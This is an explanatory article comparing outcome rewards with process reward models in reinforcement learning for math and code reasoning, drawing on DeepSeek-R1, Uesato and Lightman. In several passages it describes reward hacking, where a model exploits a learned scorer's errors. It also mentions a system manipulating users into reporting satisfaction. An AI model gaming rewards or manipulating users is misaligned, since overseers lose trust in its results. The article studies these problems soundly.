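# Whether process reward models are necessary when answers can be checked and sampling is plentiful

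## Outcome rewards, process rewards and what the question asks

Large language models solve math and programming problems better when they write out intermediate steps before the final result. Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt, while process rewards apply to its individual steps. Process rewards usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to score steps.

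PRMs are expensive because somebody has to label steps, or pay for the computation that labels them, and the finished scorer then has to run over every attempt. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that a scorer trained on human step labels picked out right solutions much more reliably than one trained on final answers. But in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training on mathematics and code rewarded outcomes, and it did very well without a PRM. These results raise the question of whether a PRM is still necessary when a program can check the answer and the model can make plenty of attempts. People who answer differently often use the same words for different things, so the terms need careful definitions.

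### One problem, scored two ways

A teacher buys five boxes of 12 pens, gives 18 pens to a colleague and shares the rest equally among six pupils. How many pens does each pupil get? Suppose a model answers in four lines:

1. Five boxes of 12 pens make 60 pens.
2. 60 − 18 = 48, so 48 pens remain.
3. 48 ÷ 6 = 8.
4. Each pupil gets 8 pens.

The right answer is 7, because 60 − 18 is 42. An answer checker is a program that checks whether a final result is right; for a programming problem, it would run the code against tests. Here it compares the 8 with a stored 7 and returns 0. It would also return 0 for an attempt that added up every number in the question, so the 0 doesn't show that the mistake is in line 2.

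A step scorer that works checks each line in turn, marking line 1 good and line 2 bad. The labels for lines 3 and 4 depend on the convention, because 48 ÷ 6 is 8 even though line 2 is wrong. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first line with a major mistake and counted every line from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. Under their convention, outcome and process feedback both show that every step of a correct solution is fine and that a wrong solution contains a mistake. Process feedback also shows where the mistake is.

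If line 3 read "48 ÷ 6 = 7" instead, the two slips would cancel, and the checker would return 1 for an attempt with two false lines. A right result reached by invalid reasoning is called a lucky answer, or false positive. Step labels would reveal the false lines, which an answer checker can't detect.

An outcome reward model, or ORM, is a learned model that scores a whole solution, unlike an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a stored one. Lightman and colleagues built theirs by sampling solutions, running an automatic answer check on each, and training a model to predict the result. A trained ORM needs no stored answer, so it can rate solutions to problems whose answers are unknown. It can also be wrong, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit its errors and gain reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The literature often confuses ORMs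 with answer checkers. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, uses "ORM" for plain checking of the final answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the ORM as reducing to exact matching wherever answers are verifiable. That usage is a problem here because the argument against PRMs depends on having a checker that is hard to fool, and an ORM is not guaranteed to be one.

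Step-level feedback can also come from either a program or a learned model such as a PRM. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a system that tests each step with a programmed check, derived from the declared types of the operation's inputs and outputs, and uses no learned step scorer. Showing that PRMs are unnecessary would therefore not show that step-level feedback is unnecessary.

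### How GRPO spreads one reward over an attempt

An outcome reward is a single number for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The usual way to train the model on all those tokens from one number is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO adapts an older method, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and instead samples a group of attempts at the same problem, using their average reward as the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, while Murphy gives about eight as common.

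Each attempt then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the average from the same starting point:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Say the model makes eight attempts at the pens problem and two of them reach the correct answer, 7. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go.

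*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) follows what it describes as recent practice and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages here would be +0.75 for right attempts and −0.25 for wrong ones. Dividing gives rare successes more weight. If one attempt in eight were right instead of two, that attempt would get +2.65. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, with or without the division.

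In the failed attempt above, line 1 is correct and line 2 contains the slip, but the tokens of both get −0.58. If the model instead wrote 48, corrected it to 42 and finished with 7, the attempt would succeed, and the tokens of the slip would get +1.73, the same as the tokens of the correction. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) make this a main complaint against outcome-only GRPO. They argue that it can't separate useful steps from incidental or spurious ones, so training can reinforce shortcuts.

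The complaint is right about a single attempt but weaker across a group. Suppose five of the eight attempts open with the correct 60, including both successful ones, and the other three open with 5 × 12 = 50. If the attempts are equally long, the net push on the correct opening is 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73, and the net push on the wrong opening is about −1.73. Outcome rewards do separate good steps from bad ones, but only by comparing attempts that contain them with attempts that don't. If a step has a small effect on the outcome, it takes many comparisons to distinguish that effect from everything else that varied.

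GRPO can also use process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version in which a PRM scores each step. The method normalizes those scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. Training can therefore reinforce one step of an attempt and discourage another.

### What a step score measures

People disagree about what makes a step "good". At least three different quantities are called step scores, and the failed attempt is enough to distinguish them. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, assuming a weak model that solves the problem one time in four when it starts from scratch.

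| Line of the attempt | Correct, given the lines before it? | Chance of still reaching 7 | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (problem only) | – | 0.25 | – |
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | yes | 0.40 | +0.15 |
| 2. 60 − 18 = 48 | no | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 3. 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | yes | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 4. Each pupil gets 8 | yes | 0 | −0.02 |

The second column is step validity, meaning whether a step is correct given what precedes it. Human labelling comes closest to measuring this. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral. The neutral label included poor suggestions that were technically still valid.

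The third column is step value, the probability that a given model reaches the right answer if it continues from that point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines a PRM's score this way. Step value is popular because nobody has to read the steps to label them. In the Math-Shepherd method, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. An ORM can end up estimating the same quantity. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM that, like their PRM, made a prediction after every step. The two differed only in their labels, which recorded whether the finished attempt reached the right answer for the ORM and whether the steps so far were correct for the PRM.

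The last column shows the change in step value, which is the step's advantage. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that process rewards should measure this change. It points out that choosing between partial solutions by value alone can keep a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and discard one that raised it by 0.20 from a poor position. The changes in the table add up to −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.25. GRPO would give a failed attempt the same advantage if it didn't divide by the standard deviation. Changes in step value therefore divide the attempt's advantage among its lines, and line 2 receives most of the penalty.

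A valid step can be useless. For example, the line "The remaining pens have to be shared equally among the six pupils" could be inserted anywhere in the solution. It is true, but it only restates the question. A scorer that measures validity would accept the line. One that measures value would give it the same score the solution already had, and one that measures the change in value would give it roughly zero. A fixed reward for each valid step would encourage padding.

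Conversely, an invalid step can still lead to the right answer. Line 2 is false, yet in the table one continuation in ten gets to 7 from there, by correcting the subtraction or by making a second slip that cancels it. To label training data, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight continuations from each step and, in one version of their labels, counted the step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. If each continuation has a one-in-ten chance, at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time, so this rule would label the false subtraction as correct in more than half of cases.

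Zhang and colleagues conclude that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a model which predicts future success should be called a value model instead. Setlur and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. For them, the purpose of a process reward is to get more right answers, and a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it searches for one. The two groups are designing for different uses. A reader who wants to rely on the reasoning needs to know whether each step is valid, while change in value looks like the better guide for speeding up learning. Unlike validity, value also depends on which model is completing the solution. A stronger model might repair line 2 nearly every time, which would raise the line's value close to 1 even though 60 − 18 = 48 would still be false.

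### What people use a PRM for

Besides providing a training reward, a PRM can select among finished attempts without further training of the model that generated them, and it can locate errors for whoever reviews or repairs a solution.

Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem one time in four, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. But a user without an answer key still has to pick one of the eight. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, which can fail when several attempts make the same error. If three of eight attempts at the pens problem make the same slip and answer 8, while two correctly answer 7, then 8 beats 7 by three votes to two. Best-of-N has a scorer rank N attempts and keeps the top one. With a perfect scorer, it would match pass@k. Zhang and colleagues sampled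 eight attempts per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, majority voting got 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%, so no selector could have improved on voting by more than 8.5 points.

Using a PRM to select among solutions requires combining its step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a low probability for any one step gives the whole solution a low score. They studied only selection, keeping the model that generated the solutions fixed and deliberately not training it with reinforcement learning. People who cite the paper in arguments about training tend to forget this limit.

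The standard test for locating errors is ProcessBench, in which a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. A scorer that is good at choosing among solutions isn't necessarily good at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues compared scorers trained on different kinds of labels. The one trained on labels from their own sampled continuations was slightly better at best-of-8 than the one trained on human labels, but far worse on ProcessBench.

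### What "necessary" could mean, and under which conditions

The strongest version of the claim that PRMs are necessary is that a model cannot learn a given ability without one. A single model that learned the ability from outcome rewards alone would refute the claim for that ability. Evidence for it would most naturally come from problems so hard that every attempt fails, where GRPO's advantages are all zero.

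A milder claim is that outcome rewards eventually work but need many more attempts. Setlur and colleagues report that their step rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as using an ORM alone. A gain that large may decide whether a project is feasible, but it doesn't make the PRM necessary for someone who can draw enough samples, and the question assumes that sampling is plentiful.

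The claim may instead be about trust, where the model learns to produce right answers but its reasoning can't be relied on. Uesato and colleagues found something like this on grade-school word problems. Feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but low rates of faulty reasoning behind the right answers required either step feedback or a learned scorer that had come to imitate it. In this experiment, step feedback was not necessary for ability but was necessary, or nearly so, for trust.

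Whether sampling is plentiful depends on how often the model succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in four has about a 90% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds once in a thousand needs about 2,300 attempts for the same chance. Each attempt also has to start from the same point, which, as Murphy notes, is fine for answering questions but much harder for tasks that involve many turns with an outside environment.

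The other condition is that answers can be checked. This is true of problems with a definite numerical answer and of code with good tests, but generally not of essays or informal proofs. Even where a checker exists, it is often available only in training, where somebody has put the correct answer, such as the 7, in the dataset. A teacher who asks a deployed model about her own pens has no stored answer to compare with. For protection against a wrong 8, she relies on majority voting, a learned scorer, or any habit of checking its own steps that the model picked up in training. Code is a partial exception because tests can be shipped with the program.

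## The case that rewarding right answers is enough

People who think a PRM is unnecessary needn't believe that steps are unimportant. They can hold that a model trained only on final results will learn to look after its own steps, because doing so gets more right answers. The behaviour they have in mind is self-checking, where the model verifies a step, revises it or backtracks within a single attempt. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

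1. The model sometimes checks its work.
2. Attempts that include a check succeed more often.
3. Training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the check.
4. With enough attempts, the difference in success stands out from the noise.

If all four hold, training makes self-checking more common even though nobody scored the individual steps. It doesn't follow that the checks are reliable.

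### How many attempts are plentiful?

Suppose a model checks its work in 20% of its attempts at a problem. It succeeds in 60% of the attempts with a check and 40% of those without, so its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. Under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, every success gets an advantage of +0.56 and every failure gets −0.44, whether or not the attempt contains a check. The average advantage is 0.6 × 0.56 − 0.4 × 0.44 = +0.16 for attempts with a check and −0.04 for those without. On average, training therefore makes checking more likely, although it discourages the check in every attempt that includes one and fails.

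Chance can hide this difference in a small sample. In 150 attempts, the model should check in about 30 and succeed in 18 of them, compared with 48 successes in the 120 attempts without a check. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is √(0.24 ÷ 30 + 0.24 ÷ 120) = 0.1. The true difference of 0.2 is therefore two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from noise. If checking raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points, reaching that threshold would take about 15,000 attempts, because detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a sample a hundred times as large.

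Rare behaviours also take many attempts to learn. If checking its work helps a model by 20 points but happens in only one attempt in a thousand, the model needs about 24,000 attempts to produce the 24 with checks that it needs to learn from. A model that never checks its work won't learn to do so, however many attempts it makes.

For this argument, sampling is plentiful when the attempts include enough examples of the useful behaviour for its benefit to be detectable. A thousand attempts are plenty if the behaviour is common and helps a lot, but far too few if it is rare and helps only a little. The two-standard-error threshold is only a rough guide, because training updates the model after each batch whether or not the result is significant, and the random errors in those updates partly cancel over time.

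### Models may check when they are in trouble

Rewarding only right answers can make a model more likely to check its work after a slip, even if checked attempts fail more often than average. They might fail more often because the model checks mainly when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose that after a slip the model succeeds 30% of the time if it checks and 10% if it carries on, while the average over all attempts is 44%. Both choices have negative average advantages, −0.14 for checking and −0.34 for carrying on. Training therefore pushes harder against carrying on, and because the probabilities of the choices must add up to one, checking becomes more likely.

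*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the next token leaves the expected update unchanged. The expected update depends on how the possible continuations from the same point compare. The argument therefore needs only a weaker second premise, that an attempt does better with a check than it would have from the same point without one.

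That result holds for the plain update, but a common form of GRPO also divides each attempt's update by its length. Liu and colleagues show that this penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success after a slip whether it checks or not, and checking doubles the length of the attempt. The average update per token is then −0.17 for checking and −0.34 for not checking, so training favours a check that achieves nothing. When an attempt is going well, the bias favours shorter answers instead. Longer answers or more frequent checks are therefore weak evidence that checking helped.

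### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence for rewarding answers alone comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had no further training to answer questions. It did this without first fine-tuning the model on worked examples of reasoning. The reward was computed by rules and gave equal weight to accuracy, which an answer checker determined, and format, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps.

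Each step of R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Under the worked example's assumptions, one step would be enough to reveal a 20-point benefit from checking, and about 30 steps would reveal a 2-point benefit. DeepSeek estimates that the computing cost $202,000, assuming GPUs rent for $2 per hour. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

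The model's answers also grew longer and included more reflection. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek reports that the count of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

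These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The list of reflective words includes "but" and "however", and longer answers contain more of nearly every word. When Liu and colleagues ran both models on 500 mathematics questions, correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, close to when the use of "wait" began to rise sharply. The four premises predict higher counts, but longer answers could account for much of the rise.

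The gain in accuracy is much harder to dismiss. R1-Zero learned to solve most AIME problems without being scored on individual steps, so a PRM can't be necessary for that ability.

DeepSeek used a wider mix of methods to train DeepSeek-R1, its model for general use. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and later used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests. It also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English. This reward applies to the reasoning text, but it is a simple count of words and doesn't judge whether a step is right.

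### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs

DeepSeek tried a PRM and dropped it for three reasons, listed under "Unsuccessful Attempts" in the Nature supplement. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labelling may work poorly and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward, and retraining the PRM to counter it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

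Steps are easy to define in the pens problem, where each line does one calculation. They are harder to define in a long attempt, which may try an idea, drop it and return to it 2,000 words later, with no obvious place to divide it. The supplement describes a related difficulty for the network that PPO trains to predict the reward. In long attempts the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward. A PRM that estimates step value has to make the same prediction. A PRM that marks validity would penalize the false 48 in the pens problem even if the model's next line corrected it to 42, which could discourage the model from writing down tentative steps that it can repair.

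Another reason DeepSeek left the steps alone is that it suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, partly because solutions written by people often leave out reflection and verification.

The worry about reward hacking applies to all learned scorers, and DeepSeek avoided learned outcome scorers on reasoning tasks for the same reason. Its plotted example comes from training with a learned preference model, where the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is as much a reason to prefer an answer checker to an ORM as to a PRM, and it doesn't count against a program that checks steps. The section on failed attempts gives no measurements from the PRM runs, so outsiders can't tell how large the scorer was, how DeepSeek labelled its data or how badly training went. DeepSeek's conclusion about PRMs is the practical judgement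 of a capable team and deserves some weight, but a controlled comparison would deserve more.

DeepSeek's conclusion is also limited. DeepSeek acknowledges that a PRM is good at reranking a model's top responses and can help guide a search, but says these advantages were small compared with the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning. It adds that its failures don't show that the approach can't produce effective reasoning models.

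DeepSeek says R1-Zero's success depended heavily on how reliable the outcome reward was. Rules worked well, and so did having a language model compare an answer with a stored one, at least when the answer was a phrase or a sentence. The company found this kind of judging much less useful for long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.

### Where the first checks come from

The argument depends on the model already checking its work sometimes, and not every base model does. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and had the same reinforcement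 learning, 250 steps with four attempts per problem. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama.

To test whether this explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed these behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at roughly 30–35%, so the extra length was not the cause. Solutions that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

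Reinforcement learning was also selective. When the examples displayed four behaviours together, it strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. This comes close to directly demonstrating the four-premise argument, because the rewards alone separated the habits that helped from those that didn't. Countdown is a favourable case, though, because the game is largely trial and error and checking a candidate takes one line of arithmetic.

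Other base models also show some reflection. Liu and colleagues found it in DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. DeepSeek says this model's pretraining data included a significant volume of reasoning traces and some web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes reflects on mathematics problems, though much less often than a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at several stages of pretraining by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait". Models could recover from the error throughout pretraining. This experiment shows that models can reflect when prompted, but the argument depends on a model sometimes reflecting unprompted.

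These findings change how to interpret some reports that reflection "emerges" in training. For example, *SRPO* (2025) describes little checking early in reinforcement learning and clear reflection and backtracking later. Training could produce that pattern by amplifying a habit too rare to notice at the start. A developer whose model lacks the habit has to teach it first, which Gandhi and colleagues did with example solutions and without needing a PRM.

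Smaller models may even learn more from examples than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 72.6%. DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning runs on a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model gave no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the longer answers became repetitive. Size can't fully explain those failures, because the Nature supplement also reports a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Qwen released the base in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, so it is unlikely to have learned to reason from such a model's outputs.

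### Better answers without visible checking

Outcome rewards could teach self-checking in this way, but a recent study suggests that self-checking often isn't what makes them work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started directly from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its base score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't take its place.

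The exception was a run that started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about 126 times as often, mostly to correct itself. So a very rare habit can become much more common with training, but the same recipe produced no comparable rise in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

A model can check its work without saying so. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of R1-style training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without the "wait, wait" phrasing. In Countdown, Qwen at first wrote things like "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training it just tried combinations until it found a solution. Counting words would miss silent checking, so Kou and colleagues' results put no firm limit on how much of it occurred. They do make it doubtful that explicit checking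 accounts for most of the improvement. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to build a PRM, because outcome rewards raised accuracy in these runs anyway.

Kou and colleagues also studied OLMo-3, an open model that already wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning. They took partial solutions, made copies containing one arithmetic error, and counted how often the word appeared in the next two sentences. Outcome training raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after partial solutions with an error, but only from 19.9% to 25.4% after those without. This is consistent with outcome training reinforcing useful checks, though the result comes from a single training run.

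In another experiment, the same team fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait", and then rewarded only its answers. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. "Wait" had probably made the solutions look checked without any real checking. Outcome rewards give a model no incentive to keep up that appearance when it doesn't lead to more right answers.

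Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether reflection goes with success. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. The test is too noisy to detect a small benefit, so this result doesn't rule out that checking helps a little. If each group had 50 answers and accuracy were near 50%, the standard error of the difference on one question would be 10 points. A true benefit of 2 points would then appear as a loss on about four questions in ten. R1-Zero may also reflect mostly on attempts that are already going badly, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. Liu and colleagues leave open whether reflection helped during training by making the model explore more.

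### What developers reward in practice

Outcome rewards are now standard for mathematics and code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes rule-based answer checking as common and GRPO as widely used. Kou and colleagues traced reinforcement-learning runs in models from several developers, and those runs also used outcome rewards. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so they are poor evidence of how companies train the largest models of 2026.

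*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the strongest mode of DeepSeek's later model outperforms all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks, but no one can infer from benchmark scores whether a step scorer contributed to them.

Developers can also give feedback within an attempt without building a PRM. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt and a teacher model supplies a training signal at every token, based on how likely the teacher was to write that token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as structurally a process reward. It rates answer checkers as the safest but sparsest source of reward, and learned step scorers as dense but exploitable. Distillation gives a dense signal with no separate scorer to exploit, but the student inherits the teacher's mistakes.

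## The case that step-level feedback adds what outcomes cannot

R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems without anyone scoring its steps. People who favour step-level feedback can accept this and still hold that the steps carry information that a final answer leaves out. Their case, which Lightman and colleagues put most fully, rests on four claims:

1. A step label shows where the error is.
2. It lets training reward the good part of a failed attempt.
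3. It penalizes invalid reasoning behind a right answer.
4. It keeps training tied to reasoning that people endorse.

Any of these could hold while the others fail, and having an answer checker weakens some of them more than others.

### What the claims need when answers can be checked

Showing where the error is should help most on hard problems. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning that another attempt failed provides little information. Suppose a model fails on 95% of its ten-line attempts, and the first error is equally likely to be in any line. A right-or-wrong label then provides about 0.3 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The location of the first error adds 3.3 bits for each failed attempt.

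Checking answers takes very little compute, and comparing enough checked attempts can also reveal which steps cause wrong answers. Step labels then only reduce the number of attempts needed, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) analyzes the size of that reduction mathematically. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on inspecting processes with many stages, implies that no number of attempts will expose a bad step that doesn't affect the results. Such a step doesn't lower accuracy either, so only someone who cares about the reasoning itself needs to find it.

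Rewarding the good part of a failed attempt matters most when every attempt fails, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. After eight failures at the pens problem, a step scorer could still reward the attempts that began with 60 pens. This helps only if the rewarded steps make progress toward the answer and aren't just valid but unnecessary.

An answer checker can't penalize correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (2025) credits PRMs with making them less likely. This matters only if such answers are fairly common and the PRM can recognize them. If faulty reasoning nearly always leads to wrong answers, outcome training already discourages it. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be largely true of mathematics. They expect more trouble where bad behaviour can produce a good result, such as when a system manipulates users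 into reporting that they are satisfied.

Human step labels keep training tied to reasoning that people endorse. Labels computed from sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, can favour steps that no person would accept, so a developer who uses them to save money gives up this benefit. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the written steps may not match the computation inside the network. The reason for wanting endorsed reasoning is oversight rather than accuracy, so it would remain even with a perfect answer checker.

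### Grade-school problems: similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first broad comparison of process and outcome feedback in November 2022. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their most outcome-based method started from a prompt with five worked examples. In each of five rounds, the model wrote 96 solutions to every training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer. For the process-based method, they fine-tuned the model on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. The main comparison is therefore between learning from right answers and imitating human-written solutions, without a PRM in either method.

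They also trained an ORM and a PRM, and used both to choose among finished solutions and to provide a training signal. The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a scorer picked one. Annotators then looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each main version of the system.

| Training signal | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
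|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

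With majority voting, training on written solutions and training on final answers led to nearly the same share of wrong answers, although a written solution supplies hundreds of tokens of guidance per problem and a final answer supplies one to four. But when the answer was right, the reasoning contained errors 19.8% of the time after training on final answers, compared with 11.4% after training on written solutions. The size of that difference is uncertain because annotators often disagreed about what counts as an error. The rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators must mark an error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one is enough.

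One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on final answers calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then multiplied by 2 to get 12, with the explanation that "there are 2 days in a day". The answer and arithmetic are right, but the explanation would confuse a pupil. Uesato and colleagues chose this as an especially bad example, but it is a mild kind of lucky answer because the underlying calculation is sound.

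The ORM learned only from final answers, yet its scores agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer, and they warn that this may be true only of such problems. When they trained the solver on the ORM's scores instead of directly on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels.

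Training on the PRM's scores did no better than training on the ORM's, as the last two rows of the table show. This was a weak test of what a PRM can do, because the PRM started from the ORM's weights and was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. Still, on these problems, a scorer that responded to the steps seems to have mattered more than human labels for the steps.

Later summaries can oversimplify this result. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues as showing that step-level feedback substantially outperforms outcome feedback. Uesato and colleagues found that advantage in reducing faulty reasoning, but not in final-answer accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) more carefully describes the final-answer accuracy as comparable and notes that the finding concerns training the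 solver.

### PRM800K and choosing among 1,860 solutions

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison with far more step labels and on harder problems, taken from the MATH collection of high-school competition questions. They released the labels as PRM800K, which covers about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the most of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly.

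In PRM800K, 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. People who want to credit the good part of a failed attempt have this sort of gap in mind. The figures exaggerate the gap, because the team sought out wrong solutions and nearly always stopped labelling at the first bad step.

Lightman and colleagues used a model based on GPT-4 to generate 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, then had each method pick one solution per problem. They report that the PRM chose a correct answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over the ORM widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

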